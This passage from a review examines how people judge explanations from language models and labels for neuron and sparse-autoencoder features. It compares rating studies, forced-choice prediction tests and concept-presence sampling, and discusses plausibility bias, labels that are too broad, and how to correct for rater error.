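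That conclusion depends on which ratings they compared. Someone who spots a wrong answer will often say they relied on their own knowledge, so leaving out those ratings removes many of the errors that people caught. When people cited their own knowledge, wrong answers averaged 4.47 and right ones 5.76. Across all ratings, right answers scored about 0.37 points higher than wrong ones. Every answer came with an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations raised trust in wrong answers.

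In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) included a group that saw no explanations. They gave high-school graduates problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out a long "reasoning trace" before it answers. There were five groups of 25 people. Each participant judged four right and four wrong answers and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The last column of the table gives sensitivity, *d*′, calculated from the acceptance rates.

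| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures only weakly support this. People who saw the full trace accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no explanation, and accepted many more right ones. Overall accuracy with the full trace was 60.4%, the same as with arguments on both sides. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points and arguments on both sides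 lowered it by 7.3 points, but with about 100 judgements of wrong answers per group, the margin of error is around 14 points.

Opposing arguments may help mainly when people do not already know the answer. In Palta and colleagues' experiment, the gap between correct and wrong answers was smaller when people saw both arguments than when they saw none. The questions needed only common sense, so people could already answer most of them, and the arguments mainly made them doubt their answers.

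Participants in the exam experiment also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They found 83% of the one-sided arguments helpful but only 56.5% of the reasoning traces, even though a different model had written the arguments afterwards. People accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful, compared with 36% when they did not, but they judged fewer answers correctly (56% compared with 67%). For both kinds of argument, by contrast, people judged more accurately when they found the explanation helpful. People gave these ratings after judging the answer, so they may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

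### From decisions to feature labels

Most participants in these experiments were students or crowdworkers, while people who review feature labels are often specialists. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that how people judge an explanation depends on their expertise. For example, the technical terms in a diagnosis may convince a layperson, while a doctor notices that the reasoning is bad. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, people with a university degree trusted wrong answers 0.5 to 0.6 points less than right ones, while the least educated group trusted them 0.19 points less. But people with a degree may not know the subject of the question.

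Data scientists, the intended users of interpretability tools, can also trust explanations too much. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about their use of two such tools. They concluded that data scientists over-trust and misuse the tools, and few participants could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. However, the study did not measure plausibility bias.

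Specialists who review labels also lack an answer they can check, which many people in these experiments had. Without an explanation, Palod and colleagues' participants judged 80% of answers correctly when they said they knew the solution, but 47%, no better than guessing, when they said they could not solve the problem. A label reviewer is usually closer to the second case. Fan and colleagues found that people trusted wrong answers much less than right ones on easy questions (3.69 against 4.98), but trusted wrong answers 0.20 points more on hard questions. Plausibility bias could therefore be larger for labels than for decisions.

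In one contrary result, a one-sided argument did not make acceptance less reliable among Palod and colleagues' participants who could not solve the problem. Wrong answers made up 53.6% of the answers they accepted with the argument and 54.3% of those they accepted without an explanation.

Labels also leave less room for persuasion. The explanations in these experiments gave reasons, often over several sentences, whereas a label such as "plural nouns" gives none. Reviewers may instead be persuaded by the activating examples shown beside the label.

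## Studies in which people rate feature labels

In a rating study, people see a label beside some activating examples and rate how well the label fits them. Researchers run these studies mainly to compare methods of writing labels, so they publish average ratings and rarely find out which labels were true.

### What raters see

The usual design comes from work on image networks. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), a study of automatic labels for neurons in such networks, had paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judge labels for up to 200 neurons per layer. Three workers compared each label with the ten images that activated the neuron most strongly. Workers needed at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. On average, they agreed with the labels.

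*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) used the ten images that most strongly activated each neuron, with four competing labels per neuron. Workers answered the question "Does description accurately describe most of the above 10 images?" for each label on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), then picked the best label. The researchers discarded a response if the label picked as best was not among those the worker had rated highest. This check catches careless workers, but someone who always preferred the best-written label would pass it. The researchers admitted that it was unclear which strongly activating images to show, and that the choice might affect the results.

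Crowdworkers make mistakes even on simple questions. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked Mechanical Turk workers whether images contained clear concepts such as "lizard", and about 13% of the answers were wrong.

For language models, the best-known early ratings are of OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 neurons, which Huang and colleagues later audited. For *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) hired contractors both to write explanations and to evaluate them. According to OpenAI's summary, GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people.

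The researchers also used human judgement to check the automated score, since a label might help a language model predict activations through wording that means nothing to people. They found that people preferred high-scoring explanations, according to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024). If the contractors, like the score, relied heavily on strongly activating text, this agreement is weak evidence that the explanations were accurate.

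### Rating a feature instead of a label

Some studies ask people to rate the feature itself. Bricken and colleagues (2023) scored features by hand against a rubric. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked people to describe each feature in their own words, then rate how interpretable it was from 0 to 100. Raters saw the tokens that activated the feature most, the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the researchers switched the feature off, and excerpts with darker shading where the activation was stronger.

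Marks and colleagues recruited their raters, whom they call crowdworkers, from the Slack channel of ARENA, whose members are machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. They do not report how many people took part or whether the raters knew which units were neurons and which were SAE features.

| How the researchers chose the units | Mean rating, neurons | Mean rating, SAE features |
|---|---|---|
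| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| The 30 with the largest effect on subject–verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| The 30 with the largest effect on a classifier of people's professions | 36.0 | 81.5 |

The features in the last row may have scored highest because they were easy to describe. Many of the features in that circuit respond to gendered pronouns or names. Some independent evidence also suggests that people understood them. The classifier had learned from biographies in which gender perfectly predicted profession, so it relied on gender. A person judged which features were irrelevant to profession, and the researchers switched those off. Accuracy on a balanced set of biographies rose from 61.9% to 88.5%.

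These ratings measure how confident people are that they have found a pattern, and nobody checked the descriptions they wrote. Someone who invents a pattern for a noisy feature can still rate it 90. The low ratings for neurons show that raters did not find a clear pattern everywhere. However, Marks and colleagues report no ratings for random excerpts, in which Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators had often seen patterns.

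Marks and colleagues noticed that annotators often mistakenly described a feature by topic, such as "text about politics", and ignored grammar, such as "plural nouns". The shading showed which words activated the feature, so the error may reflect a preference for explanations by topic. The researchers suspect that the design of the task caused it and suggest trying other instructions, but they do not say how often it occurred.

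People can notice grammar when they have reason to look for it. "Plural nouns" is the most common label in the collection McCann analysed, which comes from the same project. Marks and colleagues were studying subject–verb agreement, so the people labelling the features probably expected to find grammatical ones.

### Researchers as raters

In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) compared five prompts for the explainer. OpenAI's original prompt lists every token with its activation. The "Summary" prompt gives the plain excerpt and a list of its most active tokens, and the "Highlight" prompt puts brackets around those tokens. The other two prompts combine these approaches, and one of them includes activation values. Five of the researchers judged the labels themselves because they considered the task too difficult for crowdworkers.

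Each author rated labels for one neuron from each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. All of these neurons had original labels that scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's test. For each neuron, the authors saw its activations and five labels, and rated each label from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced it. The table also shows simulation scores for neurons selected by the same rule.

| Prompt | Rating, GPT-3.5 labels | Simulation score, GPT-3.5 labels | Rating, GPT-4 labels | Simulation score, GPT-4 labels |
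|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.49 | 0.24 | 4.37 | 0.23 |
| Summary | 4.31 | 0.29 | 4.40 | 0.23 |
| Highlight | 4.05 | 0.26 | 4.27 | 0.22 |
| Highlight and summary | 4.20 | 0.28 | 4.35 | 0.22 |
| The same with activation values | 3.84 | 0.28 | 4.31 | 0.22 |

For the GPT-3.5 labels, the prompts rank in almost the same order by rating as by simulation score, so the ratings reflected some real differences in quality. But people rated GPT-4's labels higher with every prompt, by 0.36 points on average, even though those labels had lower simulation scores.

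Plausibility bias could explain this if GPT-4's better writing impressed the raters, but there are other explanations. The simulation scores for the two explainers come from samples of different sizes, and the simulator was a version of GPT-3.5 that may have made poor predictions from subtler labels. Lee and colleagues also tested the explainers on 19 "neuron puzzles", artificial activation patterns with known answers. GPT-4's labels were slightly closer to the right answers than GPT-3.5's, which suggests that at least part of its advantage in the ratings was deserved.

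A web page for *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* shows some of the labels with their mean ratings. For one neuron, raters gave "words related to financial markets and economic conditions" a mean of 1.4 and "prepositions, specifically the word 'to'" a mean of 4.8. The first label is fluent, but the raters could see that it did not fit the examples.

Raters were less decisive when several labels fitted. For another neuron, "words and numbers that end with 'ck'" received 4.2, and a label about checks, checking and repeated numbers received 4.6. Only the first covers "truck", so they cannot both be accurate. A third label, which listed checks, the "ck" pattern and some number sequences, received a perfect 5. Adding alternatives to a label makes it fit more examples, and a rater who sees only activating examples has little reason to lower the score because the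 label is too broad.

The mean ratings on the page are all in steps of 0.2, which suggests that all five authors rated the same 48 neurons. If so, the 240 ratings for each explainer are less independent than they look, and the published margins of error are probably too narrow.

### Why "animals" can pass for "dogs"

Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 excerpts in a collection mention an animal, and 200 of those mention a dog. A feature activates only on the 200 excerpts about dogs, but the explainer labels it "animals". A rater sees the 20 excerpts on which the feature activates most strongly. All 20 mention dogs, which are animals, so the label fits every excerpt and the rater gives it full marks.

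The label's recall is 200 ÷ 200, or 1. Its precision is 200 ÷ 1,000, or 0.2, because the feature is inactive on the other 800 excerpts about animals, which the rater never sees.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, also use the example of an "animals" label for a neuron that responds only to dogs. They show that the usual crowd rating measures only recall, the share of strongly activating inputs that fit the label. The score doesn't depend on how many other inputs the label fits.

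A rater who sees only a feature's top examples cannot tell whether it responds only to dogs or to all animals, but most strongly to dogs. Both features could have the same 20 top examples, all about dogs, so the absence of cats doesn't rule out the label "animals". Something similar happened with Paulo and colleagues' "buffer" feature, whose strongest examples covered only part of what it responded to.

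Adding random excerpts helps little. Each has only a 0.8% chance of mentioning an animal but no dog, so a set of 20 would include at least one such excerpt about 15% of the time. Five random excerpts about animals would work much better. The chance that all five mention dogs, and so fail to reveal the problem, is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe a neuron from OpenAI's earlier work that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covers every use of "stop" still gets a high automated score. Gao and colleagues, who trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16 million features on GPT-4, warn that this failure becomes more severe as SAEs grow, because the features become more specific.

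Checking precision with GPT-4 as the simulator was too expensive, so the researchers also tried using word patterns as explanations, which a computer can test cheaply. The pattern for one reported feature had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while the pattern for another had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

One of the neuron puzzles closely resembles the "don't stop" neuron. Its answer is language about stopping, but only when negated. With the original prompt, GPT-4 wrote "verbs related to cessation or stopping". The researchers knew the answer, so they could count all three of its attempts as wrong. A rater who saw only "don't stop" examples would find that the label fits them all.

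Human ratings of image labels show a similar problem. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) describes a user study of labels for the highest activation range of 60 neurons. Participants gave the label "bird" high scores for precision even though most of the images showed only parts of birds, such as heads or wings. These ratings were reasonable, since people ordinarily call a picture of a bird's head a picture of a bird, but they would not reveal it if the neurons responded only to heads or wings.

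### Sanity tests for scores

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng devised two tests of whether a measure can detect a label that is too broad or too narrow. Both start with a label that matches a neuron well and a record of which inputs fit the label. The Extra Labels Test doubles the number of inputs marked as fitting by adding random ones, which imitates a label that is too broad, such as "animals" for a dog neuron. The Missing Labels Test removes the mark from a random half of the fitting inputs, which imitates a label that is too narrow. Both changes make the label worse, so its score on a good measure should fall.

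The table shows how often the score fell by more than 0.001, averaged over experiments with image and language models. Oikarinen and colleagues pass a measure only if its score falls by more than 0.001 for more than 90% of neurons on both tests, including on simulated neurons that match a label perfectly.

| Measure | Label made too narrow | Label made too broad | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | Fail |
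| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| F1 (precision and recall combined) | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | Fail |
| Correlation over all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Correlation over top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fail |

Broadening a label never lowers recall, because every example that fit before still fits. Balanced accuracy averages the share of active inputs that fit the label and the share of inactive inputs that do not. It often fails to detect overly broad labels for rare features. Suppose a feature activates on one of 1,000 inputs, and its label fits that input and one other. Precision is only 0.5, but the label is wrong about just 0.1% of the inactive inputs, so balanced accuracy is 0.9995.

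Correlation fails on OpenAI's mixture of half top examples and half random excerpts because, as in the dog example, few of the random excerpts fit the label without activating the feature.

In another comparison, Oikarinen and colleagues tested the scores on neurons whose correct labels they knew, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier. They measured how reliably each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. Correlation over all inputs averaged 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing is close to 0. Recall averaged 0.67, so recall is still useful for rejecting labels that are completely wrong.

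### Separating the design from the rater

Unbiased raters could produce these results. A careful, honest person who sees 20 examples about dogs will say that "animals" describes most of them. The researcher makes the mistake later, by treating that answer as evidence that the feature responds to animals in general, so training the raters or paying them more would not help.

High ratings for faulty labels are not evidence of plausibility bias unless the study also compares wordings, because a clumsily worded label, such as "animal-type things being mentioned", would fit the examples as well as a fluent one with the same meaning.

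Top examples can even hide a bias. If almost every label fits the examples, most ratings will be close to the maximum, so wording can't raise them much. This may have happened with Lee and colleagues' ratings of GPT-4's labels, which averaged between 4.27 and 4.40 out of 5. A better test would use labels with faults that the examples reveal, such as the one about financial markets.

### Ratings of labels known to be wrong

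As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a study that mixed deliberately false feature labels into a human rating task and reported how many of them people accepted. We therefore have no false acceptance rate for such ratings, either overall or separately for fluent and clumsy labels.

Recent studies often control for problems other than plausibility bias. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators rated interpretations of 40 SAE features without seeing the automated scores or each other's ratings. They agreed on whether the interpretation was plausible enough to pass for 37 of the 40 features, and each matched the automated decision on more than 92% of them. But the system had selected all the interpretations as its answers, and the researchers didn't add any that were deliberately wrong. They claim only that their score agrees with human judgements of plausibility, which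 is all the study can show.

Chen tested wrong labels on a language-model scorer rather than on people. The scorer's predictions had a mean correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it used the real labels for 49 GPT-2 features. Shuffling the labels among the features reduced the correlation to 0.013.

A human study could easily add the same control. But shuffled labels usually have nothing to do with the examples, so they are easy to reject. A rater who rejects them all is paying attention but might still accept "animals" as the label for a feature that responds only to dogs. A useful study would therefore also need labels with subtler errors, and would need to show raters examples that could expose those errors.

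People do reject some machine-written labels. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) had people review 100 cases in which a new explainer scored zero because its output did not match the feature's existing label. The reviewers attributed some of these mismatches to the existing label, which was ambiguous or wrong about the activating examples. The review does not show how often people detect bad labels in general, because a disagreement between two descriptions had already drawn attention to each case. The reviewers also judged labels against activating examples, so a label that was merely too broad would have looked correct.

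Artificial neurons would make it easier to plant false labels in a rating study, because researchers know exactly what activates them and could be sure the labels were false. Atkinson and Feucht describe an experiment with such neurons in which human judges compared descriptions by MAIA, a system that runs its own tests on a neuron, with descriptions by people and by an older system called MILAN. The judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's and slightly preferred them to the human ones.

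Another option is to ask people to use the label instead of rating it. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three annotators each read labels for 50 features. For each feature, they also read two similar texts and chose the one they thought activated it. A label like "animals" would not help them choose between a text about dogs and one about cats. Guessing would give 25 correct answers on average. The annotators averaged 43.67 with labels from the SAEExplainer method and 31.67 with labels from another method, Activation Oracles.

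## Studies in which people predict what a feature responds to

The annotators in *SAEExplainer* had to use labels rather than rate them, so their task had a correct answer. In this kind of test, a person predicts which inputs activate a feature, and the researcher compares the predictions with the measured activations. Good writing improves a label's score only if it helps the person predict. Researchers first developed such tests for image networks, using example pictures instead of written labels.

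### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people could predict activations in Inception V1, the older network whose visualisations Geirhos and colleagues later altered. On each trial, a participant studied reference images for one unit, with strongly activating images on one side of the screen and minimally activating images on the other. Two new photographs appeared between them, one that activated the unit strongly and one that activated it minimally. The participant chose the one they thought activated the unit strongly and rated their confidence from 1 to 3.

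Some trials used feature visualisations as reference images, while others used real photographs, which the researchers had intended as a simple baseline. The ten participants chose correctly on 82% (±4 points) of trials with visualisations and 92% (±2 points) of trials with photographs. Without reference images, they did little better than guessing.

Lenient reviewers can approve every label in an approval test, but a forced choice makes participants pick only one of two images. Unless people favour one side of the screen, their accuracy then depends only on their sensitivity, measured as *d*′ = √2 × *z*(accuracy). This gives a *d*′ of about 1.3 for the visualisations and 2.0 for the photographs.

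Participants were also much more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Both comparisons include only correct answers, so they do not show whether participants were less confident when they were wrong. In interviews and a separate rating task, participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the visualisations were.

Borowski and colleagues wanted to find the best performance people could achieve, so they took the test photographs from the extremes of each unit's range. Photographs with middling activations would probably have been harder. In a second experiment with 23 people, those who knew about such networks did not do significantly better than the others. Accuracy was only slightly higher for units that looked especially easy to interpret than for randomly chosen ones, and the difference could have been due to chance.

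Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, asked a harder question about the same network. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered a square in each. One square hid the area whose loss reduced the activation most, and the other hid the area whose loss reduced it least. Participants chose the copy they thought activated the unit more strongly.

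There were 7,350 trials, including attention checks. Crowdworkers completed 5,250 of them, with 50 people in each of five conditions, and two experts completed the rest. The crowdworkers were right on 67 ± 4% of trials with feature visualisations and 60 ± 3% with no reference images. They were right on 66% or 67% of trials in each of the other three conditions, which used photographs, partly blurred photographs, and a mixture of photographs and visualisations.

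People can do better than 50% without reference images because a square over a dog's head is more likely to matter than one over the sky. The reference images raised accuracy by only about seven percentage points. Participants in the 2020 experiment could succeed by noticing that a unit's images all contained dogs, but here they had to know which part of the dog mattered. Similarly, a label such as "the name Tom" would help a person pick out an excerpt about Tom, but not predict that the feature stops activating when someone deletes "Hello".

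The experts showed the same pattern as the crowdworkers and did not do clearly better with any one type of reference image. They were the paper's two first authors, who knew the design of the task, and Zimmermann and colleagues treated their results as an upper limit on human performance. Because the only two experts had designed the test, their results cannot show how specialists in general would do.

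### Taking away the informative images

A participant in the 2020 design could also answer by elimination, without knowing what the unit responds to. If all the minimally activating images show corn and so does one of the two test photographs, the other is the better choice.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested how much this matters. They took trials for two networks from a 2023 study with the same design by Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel. They kept the minimally activating images but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked about 25,000th out of 50,000. The replacements carry little or no information about what the unit responds to, so participants should have scored 50%.

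| Network | Accuracy in 2023 | Accuracy in the control | 95% interval | Trials | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 58.1–62.0% | 2,480 | 62 |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | 51.3–55.9% | 1,840 | 46 |

Participants beat chance for both networks, and by more for ResNet-50. When Colin and colleagues subtract the control result from the original score, the ranking reverses, with ViT-B/32 about 27 points above its control result and ResNet-50 about 23.

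The reversal depends on the subtraction. A common correction for guessing assumes that people know the answer on some share of trials and perform at the baseline on the rest. That share is

(accuracy − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline).

This measure is 58% for ResNet-50 and 57% for ViT-B/32, so the networks are about equal on it. The 2023 figures are not good evidence that people understand ResNet-50 better.

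Both corrections may also subtract too much. People in the control could do little except use elimination, so they may have relied on it more than they would have when the strongly activating images were useful. The original 83% still shows that those images helped a great deal.

Elimination does not explain the main result of the 2020 study either. In its second experiment, some trials showed a single strongly activating image and no minimally activating ones. Accuracy in these trials was 65% with a visualisation and 73% with a photograph, so people still performed above chance and most of the advantage of photographs remained.

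Colin and colleagues then replaced the forced choice with two other tasks, using SAE features from six image networks. In the first, participants saw a feature visualisation, nine strongly activating photographs and heat maps of where the feature was active. They then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to appear. The score depends on the strength of the new photograph's heat map at that point. If *p* is the share of pixels with a weaker value than the clicked one and *m* is the share weaker than the average value, a click above the average scores

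0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*) ÷ (1 − *m*).

With *m* = 0.7, a click at *p* = 0.85 scores 0.75. A click exactly at the average scores 0.5, which is the chance level whether a feature covers a small spot or half the picture.

In the second task, participants described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Agreement is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, measured with a language model.

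| Network | Click score (chance = 50) | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, but they agreed least about them. Other participants also scored lowest at locating those features. Colin and colleagues conclude that a model can feel more interpretable than it is. A similar worry applies to label reviewers, who may approve what they feel they understand. However, the average confidence ratings differ by only 0.3 points, and six networks are too few to establish how confidence and accuracy are related in general.

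The answer key for the clicks is a kind of saliency map and could be wrong. When the researchers scored the same clicks with a different heat map method, every network's score fell. ViT-B still came first and DINOv2 and SigLIP remained at the bottom, but ViT-S dropped from second place to fourth. The written descriptions had no answer key. The researchers used a vision-language model to judge whether the descriptions suited the images, which does not test whether they were faithful to the network.

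### Text labels and near misses

*SAEExplainer* comes closer to the reviewer's situation because its annotators worked from written labels. For each feature, they saw one text that activated it strongly and a near miss that did not activate it at all. They did not know which method had produced the label, and the features and texts appeared in random order. The table shows the average number of correct answers for the three annotators.

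| Source of the labels | Correct out of 50 | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.00 | 50% |
| Neuronpedia's default labels | 31.00 | 62% |
| Activation Oracles | 31.67 | 63% |
| Neuronpedia, written by GPT | 37.33 | 75% |
| Neuronpedia, written by Claude | 40.67 | 81% |
| SAEExplainer | 43.67 | 87% |

Neuronpedia's default labels came from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They are typical of the labels many researchers have used, but the newer explainers on the same site did considerably better.

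If a label settles the choice for some features and the annotator guesses on the rest, the default labels settled it for 24% of features and SAEExplainer's for 75%. The 24% may be too high, because the study did not test how well people choose without a label. A text that strongly activates a feature may stand out even without one, for example by repeating an unusual word. Zimmermann and colleagues' participants were right 60% of the time without any reference images. If annotators could also reach 60% from the texts alone, the default labels would have settled the choice for 5% of features and SAEExplainer's for 68%.

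The researchers report no margins of error or measure of agreement between annotators. One person guessing on 50 pairs will usually score between 18 and 32. If the three annotators' answers were independent, an average of 31 would be clearly better than guessing. If they tended to make the same mistakes because some labels misled all of them, that average would be only borderline. The gap of 12.67 between the default labels and SAEExplainer's is too large to be explained by chance or shared mistakes, but the gap of 3 between SAEExplainer and Claude could be due to chance.

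SAEExplainer's training may explain much of its lead. The explainer proposes six labels for a feature. Another language model writes four texts to match each label, and the label's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces. The researchers then train the explainer to prefer the best label to one that scored clearly worse. Some of the worse labels sound plausible, but their texts do not activate the feature, so the explainer learns from the kind of label that a reviewer might wrongly accept.

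One feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to the word "Hates" in film titles, but GPT-5 labelled it as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". The label is fluent and specific, and every title containing "Hates" would seem to confirm it, because "hates" is such a verb. But the feature had an activation of zero on a sentence about an analyst who "checks the figures" and "signs the report", which contains other verbs that fit the label. The researchers call this a hallucination, though the label is much too broad, like "animals" for a feature that responds only to dogs.

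### Five doctors and thirty good features

A second study with text labels used medical experts. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained SAEs on the output of systems that search for passages relevant to a medical question. A language model labelled each feature using passages and questions that activated it and two passages that did not. One label was "bone", with a short description mentioning bone tissue, regeneration and remodelling.

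Five experts read descriptions of 30 features and rated whether each feature would activate on a given passage, from 1 (definitely not) to 4 (definitely yes). Half of the 30 passages activated their feature. The researchers averaged the five ratings for each passage and report an AUROC of 0.92. This is the chance that a random activating passage has a higher average rating than a random non-activating one, so guessing would give 0.5. The panel classified 27 of the 30 passages correctly, and the three it got wrong all activated their feature.

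With 30 passages, a result of 90% is compatible with a true rate from about 74% to 97%. Bouchacourt and Brison also drew the features at random from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores. Those scores came from having a language model do the same task of predicting activations from labels, so the experts saw labels that had already passed a version of the test.

Across a wider selection of features, the language model's predictions had a mean correlation of 0.44 with the true answers on texts from the same collection, and between 0.23 and 0.33 on five other collections. The experts' correlation was 0.81. They may have been better judges, and averaging five people's predictions removes many individual mistakes, but the choice of features must account for some of the difference. Testing the experts on low-scoring features as well would have shown how much.

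The study did not require the passages on which the feature was inactive to resemble the activating ones. A passage about skin creams obviously does not fit the label "bone", so the absence of false alarms shows little about whether the labels are too broad. A passage about cartilage would have been a better test. Bouchacourt and Brison describe the evaluation as small and its results as encouraging.

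### Asking whether a concept is present

People can also help test a label without knowing that they are doing so. Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) showed crowdworkers 15 images at a time and asked them to select those that contained a concept, such as "ground beetle". The workers did not see any activations or judge whether the concept was a good label. The researchers then calculated the correlation between the workers' answers and the neuron's activations. Because nobody has to approve the label in this design, nobody can be swayed by how well it is written.

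The correlation should cover all inputs, including those with weak or no activation, but rating every input is expensive. At $0.004 per rating, three ratings for each of 50,000 images cost $600 per label. A random sample is cheaper but usually contains too few examples of a rare concept. If a concept appears in one in 1,000 images, a random sample of 90 has a 91% chance of missing it.

Importance sampling avoids this by choosing informative images more often and giving them less weight. Suppose a collection of 10,000 images contains 100 that probably show the concept. A researcher draws 50 images from these and 50 from the other 9,900. Each image's weight is its chance of being drawn under random sampling divided by its actual chance of being drawn, which is 0.02 for the first group and 1.98 for the second. If 45 images from the first group and none from the second show the concept, the estimated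 share is 45 × 0.02 ÷ 100, or 0.9%. This is about right, even though 45% of the sample showed the concept.

Oikarinen and colleagues apply the same idea to correlation. The best images to choose are those that contribute most to the correlation, which tend to have a high activation and contain the concept. The researchers don't know beforehand which images contain the concept, so they start with predictions from SigLIP, one of the networks in Colin and colleagues' study. If SigLIP misses some of these images, the estimate is still correct on average but varies more. In the example, one unexpected image from the second group would raise the estimated share from 0.9% to 2.9%.

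A bigger difficulty is that raters make mistakes. The researchers measured an error rate of 13% in a test with five neurons, in which nine people labelled each of 300 images and the images' official classes served as the answer key. Some of the answers counted as errors may have been correct, since an image can contain a lizard but officially belong to another class.

An error rate of 13% ruins the results for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 100 of 10,000 inputs, a rater will correctly mark 87 of them and wrongly mark 1,287 (13%) of the other 9,900, so only 6% of the marked inputs contain the concept. The next table shows what happens when several people rate every input and the majority decides. The last column gives the correlation for a perfect label, where the feature is on exactly when the concept is present.

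| Raters per input | Correctly marked | Wrongly marked | Share of marks that are correct | Correlation for a perfect label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 1,287 | 6% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 95 | 458 | 17% | 0.39 |
| 9 | 100 | 29 | 77% | 0.88 |

Using nine raters solves most of the problem but requires 90,000 ratings. Oikarinen and colleagues use fewer ratings and combine them with an estimate of how common the concept is, using Bayes' rule. With an error rate of 13%, each "yes" multiplies the odds that the concept is present by 0.87 ÷ 0.13, or 6.7, and each "no" divides them by the same number. If the concept appears in 1% of inputs, one "yes" raises the probability to 6%, two raise it to 31% and three to 75%, whereas a simple average of two "yes" answers would give 100%.

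They also tried a version in which SigLIP supplies a separate starting probability for each image. If that probability is 50%, two "yes" answers raise it to 98%. This version was more accurate in their tests, but it mixes human judgement with a model's.

Bayes' rule works this way only if raters make mistakes independently. People who confuse ground beetles with other beetles will tend to mark the same wrong images, so three such raters' answers will look like three separate pieces of evidence. The same problem arises when several reviewers check a label against the same misleading examples.

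The 2025 version of the work estimated that sampling reduced the cost about 30-fold and pooling about 5-fold, for a combined reduction of 150-fold. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues lowered these estimates to about 13-fold, 3-fold and 40-fold in *Beyond Top Activations*, the version published in 2026 at the computer vision conference CVPR.

The method let the researchers test 1,000 labels for $720, with two raters for each of 90 images per label. The labels came from five methods and described 100 neurons in each of two image networks. Linear Explanations, which chooses a concept to match a neuron's whole range of activation, did best. Two methods that use large language models did no better than simpler ones. The researchers think the two methods' labels are too specific because they are based only on the strongest activations.

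The winning method may have had an advantage because it uses SigLIP to choose its labels, and SigLIP also chose the images and supplied the starting probabilities. For one network, the method's average correlation was 0.24 when the starting probabilities came from SigLIP, but 0.15 when every image started at 1%. It still came first in the second case, but the runner-up scored 0.12, and the standard errors were nearly 0.02.

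Even the best methods averaged only about 0.2, which Oikarinen and colleagues call quite low. Most of these labels probably described their neurons poorly. The table shows that a perfect label could score that badly with a single rater, but when SigLIP alone judged which images contained the concepts, the best method still averaged only 0.24 for one network and 0.30 for the other.

### Would people have approved these labels?

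None of these studies with written labels asked people whether they would accept the labels. In *SAEExplainer*'s test, for example, an annotator misled by the label about verbs would have chosen the wrong text. But after reading a list of film titles, the same person might have approved the label, or might have thought it odd that every title had the same verb. The 62% for Neuronpedia's default labels therefore cannot be converted into a false acceptance rate.

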